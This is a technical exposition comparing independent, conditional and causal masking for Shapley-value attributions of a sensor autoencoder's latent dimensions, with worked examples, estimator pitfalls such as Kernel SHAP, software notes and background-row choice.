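An engineer who sees thermometer A read 90 can expect thermometer B, on the same pipe, to read about 90 too. But if she types 90 into A's column of the data file, B's column doesn't change. Seeing the 90 is an observation, and typing it is an intervention. In causal inference, the notation for the first is $E[Y \mid X_A = 90]$ and for the second is $E[Y \mid do(X_A = 90)]$.

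Janzing and colleagues draw the situation as a diagram. An arrow runs from each real measurement to its input slot, and another from each slot to the output. No arrows run between slots. Setting the slots in coalition $S$ by hand cuts the arrows that lead into them from the real measurements. The other slots still receive their values from the plant, with the same frequencies as before:

$$P(X_{\text{rest}} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = P(X_{\text{rest}})$$

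The value of a coalition is then

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})],$$

which is independent masking. The derivation also explains why it makes sense to draw whole background rows, since the intervention doesn't touch the absent features' relations with one another.

This argument assumes only that the encoder's inputs determine its output, which is true of any deterministic program. Most causal arguments need assumptions about what drives what, such as whether pressure raises temperature or the reverse. Here, we can change one slot and hold the rest fixed even when the plant's measurements are correlated. The weakness is that the encoder has to process pairs such as 90 and 60 that the plant may never produce. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* concedes this, even though two of its three authors also worked on the original argument.

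Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's explainer for tree models has since changed to match this argument, and SHAP's documentation now describes the independent masker as "true to the model". Chen and colleagues think the right rule depends on the purpose, but they recommend independent masking for most uses of explainable AI because most users want to explain the model itself. Their example is a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused the loan.

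### An unused input gets zero

An input with no effect on the output makes a good test of a masking rule. Janzing and colleagues use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with two inputs that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. On the sample $(1, 1)$ the output is 1 and the base value is ½, so the attributions must sum to ½. Independent masking assigns all of it to $x_1$. Conditional masking assigns ¼ to each input, because knowing that $x_2$ is 1 shows that $x_1$ is also 1.

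This seems to contradict Shapley's theory, in which a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. But that guarantee is about $v$, not $f$. Under conditional masking, $x_2$ does add something to $v$, although $f$ makes no use of it. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state the requirement in terms of $f$. They call feature $i$ a dummy if

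$$f(x_i, x_{\text{rest}}) = f(x_i', x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\ x_i' \text{ and } x_{\text{rest}},$$

and their Dummy axiom says that a dummy feature must get an attribution of zero. Independent masking satisfies the axiom, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any coalition $S$ without $i$ and any background row, the masked inputs for $S$ and $S \cup \{i\}$ differ only in position $i$, so $f$ has the same output on both.
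2. Averaging over the rows gives $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$, so every bracket in the Shapley formula is zero, and so is $\phi_i$.

The proof holds for any background data, whether it consists of a hundred rows, one row, or badly chosen rows.

Sundararajan and Najmi care about the axiom because of audits. Suppose a model obeys a rule against using a certain attribute. Conditional masking may still give that attribute a large attribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model breaks the rule. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had a weight of zero, yet conditional masking gave them nonzero attributions.

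Taken literally, the axiom does little for an encoder like CLAIRE's. Its first layer connects every sensor to 128 neurons, and ordinary training is unlikely to leave all 128 weights at exactly zero. Fortunately, the same proof gives a more useful result. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, measure a feature's functional relevance, $R_i$, as the largest change in output that a change in this feature alone can cause. Each bracket in the Shapley formula is an average of such changes, and the weights in front of the brackets sum to 1. Under independent masking, therefore,

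$$|\phi_i| \le R_i.$$

Under independent masking, a sensor that can change latent dimension 17 by at most 0.01 can't get an attribution larger than 0.01, however closely it tracks the sensors that matter. Conditional masking has no such limit. In the example with two equal inputs, it gives $x_2$ an attribution of ¼ even though $x_2$ has a functional relevance of 0.

The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, since a sensor can have an attribution of zero on one sample even if the encoder uses it, as the linear case shows.

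### The linear case

Suppose a latent dimension is a weighted sum of the readings, $z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, as in an autoencoder with no nonlinear functions. Let $m_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ in the background data. Averaging over the background rows replaces each absent reading with its mean:

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j m_j$$

Adding feature $i$ to the coalition replaces $w_i m_i$ with $w_i x_i$. The change is $w_i(x_i - m_i)$ whatever else the coalition contains, and the average of identical changes is that same change:

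$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - m_i)$$

For a linear encoder, independent masking attributes to each input its weight times its deviation from the background mean. This is the same formula as for independent inputs, but here it holds however strongly the inputs correlate, because the calculation doesn't use the correlations. Even a sensor with a large weight gets zero attribution on any sample where its reading equals the background mean. Only the column means of the background data affect the attributions of a linear encoder, but for a nonlinear encoder the rest of the background distribution matters too.

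The two thermometers, A and B, always agree and average 60. An encoder could compute $z = A$ or $z = (A + B)/2$, and its latent values on real data would be the same. When both thermometers read 90, independent masking attributes 30 to A and 0 to B for the first encoder, and 15 to each for the second.

Two encoders with identical outputs on all real data can get different explanations because they are different programs, and a broken sensor exposes the difference. If thermometer B sticks at 60 while the fluid is at 90, the first encoder's latent value stays at 90 and the second's falls to 75. These drops of 0 and 15 equal B's attributions for the two encoders. Sensor faults break correlations just as independent masking does, so the masking is quite realistic for an engineer who wants to know how much a latent value depends on one instrument.

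Researchers who agree about the Dummy axiom still disagree about this formula. Two inputs with equal weights and equal readings get different attributions if their background means differ. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. They prefer to compare the sample with a single reference input, which the user can choose to suit the question. For example, the reference for a rejected loan applicant could share the applicant's age, so that age, which the applicant can't change, gets no attribution. Janzing and colleagues see no failure, because the reading farther from its mean contributes more to the output's distance from the average. Their argument is stronger as long as the base value is the average output, since the attributions then add up to exactly that distance.

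### Why a disconnected pixel can still get credit

An experiment in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) seems to contradict the Dummy proof. Kar and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using neurons that send all-or-nothing pulses and weights limited to either 0 and 1 or −1, 0 and 1. A pixel can therefore have zero weight to every neuron in the hidden layer, and such a pixel can't affect the output. They counted a pixel as relevant if its SHAP value exceeded a threshold in either direction. On average, 47% of the relevant pixels had no connection to the network.

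That average covers three runs with different sample sizes:

| Sample size | Disconnected pixels among those SHAP marked relevant | Mean computation time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.45% | 4.7 s |
| 100,000 | 46.34% | 38.3 s |
| 1,000,000 | 36.95% | 173.6 s |

Kar and colleagues say that they used the Python SHAP library, but they don't name the explainer, the masker, the background data or the threshold, so we can't be sure what went wrong. But the Dummy proof shows that the exact Shapley value of a disconnected pixel is zero under independent masking, so either the run used another masking rule or the software's estimates were inaccurate.

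The trend in the table suggests that the estimates are bad. With conditional masking, a disconnected pixel that correlates with connected ones has a nonzero target attribution, and the estimate would approach that target as the sample grew. The share of disconnected pixels would then level off, but it was still falling at a million samples. Kernel SHAP is a plausible cause, and it uses independent masking by default, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

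Kernel SHAP can credit an input that has no effect on the output. If an output is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both present and 0 otherwise, and $x_3$ has no effect, the exact attributions are ½, ½ and 0. Kernel SHAP fits a line to a sample of coalitions and forces the attributions to sum to 1. If the sample contains only the coalitions $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, both of which have output 0, the best fit gives zero to $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the constraint then gives $x_3$ an attribution of 1. The additivity check still passes because the attributions sum to 1.

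Adding the complement of each sampled coalition fixes this example, but the problem returns with more complicated interactions. Suppose the output is 1 when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise, so input 4 has no effect. Sampling the coalitions $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ with their complements gives ½ to each of the first three inputs and −½ to the unused one.

The problem goes away with few features. With ten, for example, Kernel SHAP's default number of samples is enough to cover every coalition. An image of 784 pixels has about $10^{236}$ coalitions, so even a million samples would cover a negligible share of them.

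Linear functions are also safe. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), the estimate is exact for an additive value function once the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine every coefficient. This fits the tests that Janzing and colleagues ran with Kernel SHAP on linear functions of 3 and 10 features, where the features with zero weight had by far the most precise attributions. The background mean differed slightly from the true mean, and each feature's weight multiplied that error, so a weight of zero removed it.

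Kar and colleagues blame SHAP's black-box approach, which doesn't use the connections inside the network, but that can't be the whole explanation. The permutation estimator is also a black-box method, and it gives a disconnected pixel an attribution of exactly zero after a single cycle, because switching that pixel never changes the output.

This assumes that the network is deterministic, which may not hold here. Several networks in the study convert each image into random trains of pulses. If the software drew new pulses for every evaluation, some of the noise would end up in the attributions of disconnected pixels, as it does when dropout stays on. Larger samples would also reduce this error.

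Users can easily check the size of such errors for an encoder by adding a fake sensor filled with random numbers and having the wrapper function delete it before calling the encoder. The fake sensor's true attribution is zero under independent masking, so any nonzero attribution is error. If a real sensor's attributions are no larger than the fake one's, its rank is meaningless. The check is most useful with Kernel SHAP, because the permutation estimator always gives the fake sensor zero when the encoder is deterministic, even if the estimates for real sensors are still imprecise.

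### Turning a knob in the plant

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that the encoder's input slots are distinct from the real measurements, but choose not to separate them. They point out that changing one real quantity usually changes others. For example, turning up a heater warms the fluid and raises the thermometer reading. Their value function has the same form, $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but the intervention is on the real quantities, so absent features respond if they are causally downstream of the features in $S$.

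Suppose a latent dimension equals 0.1 times the temperature and doesn't use the heater setting at all. On the sample to explain, the heater is 10 units above its mean and the temperature is 8 degrees above its mean, which is what one would expect at that setting. The latent value is then 0.8 above average. The heater might warm this fluid, or it might warm another tank and merely rise and fall with the temperature because both follow the same production schedule:

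| Rule | Heater | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Independent masking, either plant | 0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional masking, either plant | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Causal, heater warms this fluid | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Causal, shared schedule only | 0 | 0.8 |

Causal Shapley values separate a feature's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other features. Independent masking captures only the direct effect. Heskes and colleagues object that it therefore overlooks root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects the output through features downstream of it. Conditional masking doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the heater the same credit in both plants.

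A model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., illustrates the objection. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. With independent masking, the two predictions get nearly the same attributions, mostly to temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December, and causal Shapley values reflect this by also attributing part of each prediction to the season.

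Defenders of independent masking can reply that this question is about the weather or the plant, not the model. If a contractor moves the heater to another tank, the causal attributions change even though the encoder's weights do not. Raskutti and colleagues argue more generally that whether a function depends on an input and whether an intervention in the world has an effect are separate scientific questions, so a method for answering one is not a poor attempt to answer the other.

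Causal values also require knowledge that the encoder doesn't contain. The user must supply at least a partial causal order of the features and say whether features on the same level share a hidden cause or influence each other. For bicycle rentals, Heskes and colleagues could put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. A similar order for hundreds of semiconductor sensors would take a process engineer a lot of work, and CLAIRE's ranking identifies its sensors only by number.

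The reply justifies independent masking for explaining an encoder. It doesn't justify it for root-cause analysis, one of the uses Ghahramani and Zhou propose, because a root cause is a fact about the plant. If the heater is too hot, the thermometer can rank first while the heater gets an attribution of zero. The ranking lists the readings through which the signal enters the encoder, and an engineer still has to work out separately what to adjust in the plant.

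## The case for conditional masking: respect how the inputs go together

When thermometer B fails, an engineer can still estimate its reading well from thermometer A, which is on the same pipe. Independent masking does not use this relationship, by design. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that an explanation should use it. They want $v(S)$ to be as close as possible to the model's actual output, given only the readings in $S$. They choose the conditional expectation because it minimizes the expected squared error.

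With conditional masking, $v(S)$ is the best prediction of an encoder's latent value from the sensors in $S$. A sensor's attribution is how much that prediction changes when its reading is added, averaged over all orders of adding the readings. A sensor can therefore have a nonzero attribution even if the encoder ignores its reading.

### An unused input with an attribution of 0.8

Suppose an encoder computes a latent dimension $z = 2x_1$ and ignores a second input, $x_2$. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so the base value is 0. For the sample $(1, 1)$, $z$ is 2.

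The two masking rules disagree only about what $z$ is worth when $x_2$ alone is known. Independent masking fills in $x_1$ from the background, where it averages 0. Conditional masking uses the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2 = 1$. For normal variables, this is the mean of $x_1$ plus the covariance divided by the variance of $x_2$, times the deviation of $x_2$ from its mean:

$$E[x_1 \mid x_2 = 1] = 0 + \frac{0.8}{1}(1 - 0) = 0.8$$

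| Known features | $v(S)$, independent masking | $v(S)$, conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

Each input comes first in one order and second in the other. Independent masking gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(2-0) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0,$$

and conditional masking gives

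$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(2-1.6) = 1.2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.6-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0.8.$$

Someone who learns $x_2$ first raises the guess for $z$ from 0 to 1.6. Someone who already knows $x_1$ learns nothing more from $x_2$. The 0.8 is the average of these two changes, and it does not mean that raising $x_2$ would raise $z$. (It equals the correlation only because the weight happens to be 2. With $z = 3x_1$, the attribution of $x_2$ would be 1.2.)

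For the sample $(1, -1)$, the encoder's output is still 2, but the attributions become 2.8 and −0.8. Given only $x_2 = -1$, the expected latent value is −1.6, so learning $x_1$ afterwards raises the estimate by 3.6. The ignored input $x_2$ gets a negative attribution because its value alone gives a misleadingly low estimate of $z$.

### One explanation for models that agree on the data

As long as the two thermometers agree, the encoders $z = A$, $z = (A+B)/2$ and $z = 6A - 5B$ produce the same latent values. When both thermometers read 90 and the background average for each is 60, independent masking attributes 180 to A and −150 to B for $z = 6A - 5B$. Conditional masking attributes 15 to each thermometer for all three encoders, because either reading alone is enough to predict the latent value.

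Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make a general version of this argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the set of input combinations that can occur. If a few underlying quantities drive many sensors, the sensor readings obey constraints such as $A - B = 0$. Adding any multiple of the left-hand side to a model's formula doesn't change its output on the data. Such changes don't affect conditional attributions, but they can make independent ones almost anything. This is a concern for autoencoders because the three thermometer encoders have the same reconstruction loss on clean data, so which one training produces may depend on its random starting point or on another term in the loss.

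The broken-sensor argument for independent masking still holds, because the third encoder's latent value jumps from 90 to 240 if thermometer B sticks at 60. But the attributions of 180 and −150 are a poor guide to which instruments carry the information in $z$.

Sundararajan and Najmi worried that conditional masking might make a model appear to use an attribute that it ignores. Frye and colleagues show that independent masking creates the opposite problem for audits, because it can too easily make a model appear not to use an attribute. They trained a neural network on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when only the sex column was switched. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. Independent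 masking now gave sex an overall attribution of zero, while conditional masking gave similar explanations for both networks.

Neither result is enough to decide an audit. The zero correctly shows that switching the sex column has no effect. The conditional attribution shows that sex still predicts the output, but that would be true of any model whose predictions correlate with sex, whether or not the model reconstructs sex from other columns.

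### Predictive information and broken correlations

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues compared conditional masking with retraining. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten yes-or-no features about people's drug use to predict whether someone had taken LSD. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched its conditional attribution in a single forest trained on all ten features. Their theory predicts this match when the model is close to the best possible predictor.

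Retraining an autoencoder on each subset of sensors fails because the latent coordinates move. Conditional masking instead keeps the trained encoder's latent values fixed and measures how well each subset predicts them. The requirement of a near-perfect predictor then holds automatically, because the target is the encoder's own output. However, this output has no independent meaning, so while attributions for LSD use also provide information about people, those for latent dimension 17 show only which sensors predict it.

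Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment is closer to fault detection. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five features followed the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, found all the outliers. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. With independent masking, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional masking produced far fewer errors.

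When independent masking replaces some readings of the outlier being explained with values from a row with the opposite hidden value, it breaks the correlations and creates new outliers. But conditional masking had an advantage here that it lacks in practice, because Frye and colleagues had written the formulas that generated the data and could sample the conditional distributions directly.

Frye and colleagues compared the two kinds of masking on real measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Seven of the eight features are lengths and weights, which rise and fall together. They trained a neural network to classify the animals as older or younger than the median age, then averaged each feature's attributions towards the correct answer. This average should represent the feature's share of the model's accuracy. Independent masking gave one feature a large negative share, as if the model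 would do better without it, while conditional masking gave every feature a positive share. An encoder's attributions can't be checked this way, because a latent value is neither correct nor incorrect.

### Estimating what the missing readings would be

For real sensors, no one knows the conditional distributions, and each coalition needs a different one. Aas and colleagues start with the simplest assumption, that all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Given the readings in $S$, the remaining features are then also normal, with mean

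$$\mu_{\text{rest}\mid S} = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

and covariance

$$\Sigma_{\text{rest}\mid S} = \Sigma_{\text{rest},\text{rest}} - \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S,\text{rest}}.$$

In the two-input example, these give a mean of 0.8 and a variance of $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$. For a linear encoder, the mean is enough. For a nonlinear encoder, one draws perhaps 100 fillings from this distribution, runs the encoder on each and averages the latent values.

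$\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are estimated from the training data only once, but each coalition needs its own matrix inverse, which takes roughly $k^3$ operations for $k$ known sensors. A permutation cycle over 500 sensors passes through about 1,000 coalitions, so the inverses alone take on the order of 30 billion operations, compared with 7 billion multiplications for CLAIRE's encoder runs. The inverses don't depend on the sample, so they can be reused if every wafer has the same feature orders. A more awkward problem arises when sensors nearly duplicate one another, because $\Sigma_{S,S}$ is then close to having no inverse and small errors in the estimated covariances have large effects. shapiq's Gaussian method adds a small constant to every feature's variance in such cases.

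Many sensors have skewed readings, which a normal distribution fits badly. A Gaussian copula replaces each reading with the normal value of the same rank, so the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. It then applies the normal formulas and converts the results back. This takes little extra computation and accounts for the shape of each sensor's distribution, but it still misses relationships that the normal formulas can't represent, such as a valve being open at low and high temperatures but closed in between.

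Aas and colleagues' third method looks for training rows that resemble the sample on the known features. It computes a distance $D_S$ between the sample and each row, using only the features in $S$ and allowing for their scales and correlations, and gives the row a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{D_S^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The value $v(S)$ is then a weighted average of the encoder's outputs, with the absent readings taken from these rows. A small $\sigma$ uses only close rows and gives noisy estimates. As $\sigma$ grows, the rows' weights become more equal and the method approaches independent masking. Tuning $\sigma$ for every coalition and sample took so much computation that Aas and colleagues also tried a shared value for coalitions of the same size and a fixed value of 0.1.

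Using nearby rows works well when $S$ has up to about three features. With more, hardly any row is close on all of them, and the normal and copula methods do better, so Aas and colleagues also combine the methods. Nearby rows are also scarce for unusual samples, which are often the ones people want explained. If both thermometers read 90 but all the training rows are near 60, the rows nearest to a known reading of 90 still have B near 60. The normal formula would extrapolate to a B near 90, which is right only if the thermometers still agree at temperatures outside the training data.

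A variational autoencoder can learn all the conditional distributions at once. Frye and colleagues train one on complete rows, together with a second encoder that receives the features in $S$ with all others set to −1, a value that never occurs in their data. They train the second encoder to produce the same distribution of latent values from the partial row as the first does from the complete one. Decoding samples from that distribution gives plausible values for the absent features. The user has to train a separate autoencoder to explain the original one, and tune its layer sizes, latent dimensions and learning rate, but can then reuse it for any model of the same data.

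Direct regression predicts the encoder's output without filling in the missing readings. Because the conditional expectation minimises squared error, a network trained to predict $f(x)$ from randomly masked rows learns $v(S)$ itself. Frye and colleagues needed about a tenth as many model evaluations with this method as with the variational autoencoder. The network has to be retrained for each new encoder. After that, computing attributions requires no encoder runs, and one network with 64 outputs could in principle cover all 64 of CLAIRE's latent dimensions.

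They compared the methods by the mean squared difference between the model's full output and the estimated $v(S)$:

| Data | Independent masking | Variational autoencoder | Direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The figure cannot be zero, because part of the input is always unknown. For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could compute the lowest achievable figure, 0.0436, and direct regression nearly reached it.

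### When the second model is wrong

Independent masking needs only the encoder and some rows of data. Conditional masking also needs a model of how the inputs depend on each other, and errors in that model affect the attributions. If the estimated correlation in the two-input example were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the attributions would be 1.4 and 0.6 instead of 1.2 and 0.8. The additivity check would not catch this error, because both pairs sum to 2.

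Supporters reply that one can at least compare such errors without knowing the right answer. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, describe how this works in their software package of that name, which reports the same measure as in Frye and colleagues' comparison. The measure splits into two parts:

$$E\bigl[(f - \hat v)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(f - v)^2\bigr] + E\bigl[(v - \hat v)^2\bigr]$$

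The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect estimate, and it is the same for every method. The second term is the error in the estimated value function $\hat v$. When only $x_2$ is known in the two-input example, the first term is $4 \times 0.36 = 1.44$. The estimate that uses a correlation of 0.6 scores 1.60, so its own error is 0.16. Independent masking scores 4.

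In practice, only the total is visible. It can rank methods, but it can't show how far the best one is from the truth. It also measures errors in $v$, which can partly cancel in the Shapley formula. The ranking is still useful, because Jullum and colleagues cite simulations in which methods with lower totals usually gave more accurate attributions.

Aas and colleagues found that, for a linear model with three normally distributed features, all their methods beat ordinary Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they measured accuracy as closeness to the true conditional attributions, so their comparison can't show which masking rule is better. By that standard, the independent attributions $(2, 0)$ are wrong even when the software computes them perfectly, though Janzing and colleagues would say they are the right answer to a different question.

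### What the software offers

Most SHAP implementations assume independent features, as Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues note in *Corr-SHAP* (2026). The R package shapr and its Python companion, shaprpy, offer the widest choice of conditional methods. Jullum and colleagues describe shapr 1.0.4 and shaprpy 0.2. The packages include the normal, copula, nearby-row, variational-autoencoder and regression methods, and one that grows a decision tree for each coalition and samples from the matching leaf. Growing a tree or fitting a separate regression for each coalition is impractical with hundreds of sensors. The user also supplies the base value. The package's recommended value is the mean of the response the model was trained to predict, but a latent dimension has no such response, so its average over the training rows is the natural choice.

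The Python package shapiq includes Gaussian, copula and "generative conditional" imputers. The Gaussian imputer accepts any function as the model and, by default, draws 100 samples of the masked features per coalition. It stores a single number for each sample, so an encoder's wrapper has to return one latent dimension at a time. It also rejects features with two or fewer distinct values, such as on-off switches and sensors stuck at a constant.

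The generative conditional imputer is only roughly conditional. According to shapiq's source code, it trains a set of decision trees to find similar rows and draws up to ten of the background rows most similar to the sample. It measures similarity on the whole sample, including the features that should be absent, and uses the same rows for every coalition. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated in the two-input example and the chosen rows are all very close to $(1, 1)$. When only $x_2$ is known, the imputer fills in $x_1$ with values near 1, so $v(S)$ is near 2. Each input then gets an attribution of about 1, although correct conditional masking would give 2 and 0. A user who wants conditional attributions for continuous sensors is better off with the normal or copula imputer.

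The SHAP library has a masker called Impute, which fills in absent features using the known ones. The documentation describes it as producing conditional attributions, but does so on the page for the linear-model explainer, which uses only the mean and covariance of the data. Impute's own page lists "linear" as the default method, does not mention nonlinear models, and describes the constructor as building a different masker, Partition. The general explainer's page lists support for "any combination of a model and masker", but the documentation has no example of Impute with a neural network. As of version 0.52.0, the documentation therefore supports using Impute with a linear encoder but does not establish that it can be used with a nonlinear one.

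To test this on the two-input example, one can write $z = 2x_1$ as an ordinary Python function, so that the library can't recognise it as linear, and pass it to the general explainer with Impute and suitably correlated data. The result should be close to $(1.2, 0.8)$. Passing this test would not guarantee correct results for a nonlinear encoder, because a masker that fills in only the single most likely value loses the spread around it. For the latent dimension $|A - B|$, filling in B with the value predicted from A gives a gap of 0, although the thermometers usually differ by a degree.

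Within the library, it is safer to write a custom masker. According to SHAP's *Using a custom masker*, the general explainer accepts any function that takes a coalition and a sample and returns one or more masked rows to average over. For an encoder, this function could use the normal-distribution formulas to draw 100 sets of values for the masked features. The documented arguments of SHAP's Kernel SHAP explainer include a table of background data but no masker.

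The Partition masker groups features by their correlations and, as the SHAP documentation puts it, "respects a hierarchical structure of the data", but it is not a conditional masker. It takes the absent readings from background rows, at most 100 by default, without regard to the known readings. The grouping restricts which coalitions count, so features in the same group mostly enter together, and the group's credit is then divided among its members. The results are called Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to teams. With the two thermometers in one group, fewer masked inputs pair a 90 with a 60, but some still do when the masker divides the credit between them. In the two-input example, Partition gives $(2, 0)$, as independent masking does.

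### Three datasets and two questions

Chen and colleagues recommended independent masking for most purposes, but also looked for cases where conditional masking does better. They used only linear models, for which they could compute conditional attributions from the normal formulas.

Chen and colleagues' first dataset comes from a US health survey of 25,535 people. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. Independent masking gave body mass index zero credit. Conditional masking gave it some of the credit because it correlates with the features in the model, and the other features' shares shrank. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation, even columns the model doesn't use. They think this could help detect hidden reliance on a sensitive attribute,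 but note that a plain correlation analysis can do that too.

The loan experiment tested whether attributions help applicants. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default using data from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset up to ten of them to the average, starting at the top. Predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking than with the conditional one, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because no other ranking could have done better on this test. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, and a feature's independent attribution is exactly how much resetting it to the mean lowers the log odds. The test does address a refused applicant's question about which changes would lower their predicted risk, although in real life, changing one's income tends to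 change other entries on the form as well.

For gene discovery, the goal was to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the rest zero weight. Conditional masking recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking, because it credited genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated gene.

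An Elastic Net, a linear model with an extra penalty that spreads weight over correlated genes, gave much the same benefit faster. Explained with independent masking, it recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso did, and it did about as well as the Lasso with conditional masking. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the quantities for conditional masking took six hours on a laptop. CLAIRE's denoising training may likewise reward an encoder for relying on several related sensors rather than one. If so, independent masking would already spread some of the credit among them, but Ghahramani and Zhou did not test this.

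Chen and colleagues conclude that the right masking rule depends on whether the user wants an attribution that is true to the model or true to the data. For an encoder, independent masking suits someone deciding how carefully to maintain thermometer B. Someone deciding whether B is redundant needs to know what information B provides about the latent value beyond what the other sensors provide. Conditional masking comes closer to measuring this, but it averages B's contribution over all coalitions, so even an exact duplicate of another sensor gets half the credit. Comparing $v(S)$ with and without B when all the other sensors are known would measure it directly.

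### Splitting an attribution into direct and indirect parts

Separating direct from indirect effects, as Heskes and colleagues do, is one way to keep both kinds of information. They developed the method for causal Shapley values, but the arithmetic also works for conditional masking. When a feature joins the coalition, we first insert its value and leave the distribution of the absent features unchanged. The resulting change in the average output is the direct effect. We then update the distribution of the absent features to reflect the inserted value, and any further change in the average output is the indirect effect.

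In the two-input example, inserting $x_2$ first changes nothing, since the encoder ignores it. Updating $x_1$ then raises the expected output by 1.6. Inserting $x_1$ changes the output by 2 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, and updating $x_2$ has no further effect. Averaging over the two orders gives:

| Input | Direct part | Indirect part | Conditional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
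| $x_1$ | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The split shows that all of $x_2$'s attribution comes from its correlation with $x_1$. The direct part is always zero for an input that the encoder ignores, so the split addresses the concern behind the Dummy axiom without discarding the correlation.

However, the direct part of $x_1$ is 1.2, while independent masking gives $x_1$ an attribution of 2. The direct part is smaller because, when $x_2$ is already known, it counts only the step from the expected $x_1$ of 0.8 to the actual 1, not the full step from the background mean. It therefore still depends on the estimated correlation and any error in it. An analyst who wants a number that depends only on the encoder and the background rows must also compute the independent attribution and report $(2, 0)$ beside $(1.2, 0.8)$.

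## Which background rows, and how many

With independent masking, the exact attributions depend only on the encoder, the sample and the background rows. The analyst usually can't change the encoder or the sample but can choose the background rows, and that choice can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a latent dimension is $z = 2x_1$ and the sample has $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1$ averages 0 in the background, its attribution is $2(1-0) = +2$. If it averages 3, the attribution is $2(1-3) = -4$. The sample's latent value is 2 in both cases, which is above the first background's average of 0 and below the second's average of 6.

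### Attributions as comparisons

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat a Shapley attribution as the answer to a contrastive question about why a model produced one output rather than another. For an encoder, the question is why a latent dimension has its value for this sample rather than the values it has for the background rows. They argue that existing methods produce different attributions because each compares the sample with different reference inputs. In their view, the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately rather than treat the choice as a technical detail.

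They treat each background row as a separate game and then combine the results. An encoder with $z = x_1 x_2$ shows why this is useful. The sample is $(2, 3)$, so $z$ is 6, and there are two possible background rows:

| Known features | $v(S)$, background row $(1, 0)$ | $v(S)$, background row $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
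| both | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

With the row $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so the attributions are $(1.5, 4.5)$. With the row $(0, 1)$, it adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so the attributions are $(4, 2)$. Both rows have a base value of 0 and both pairs of attributions sum to 6, but the ranking flips, so two backgrounds with the same base value can give different rankings of the inputs.

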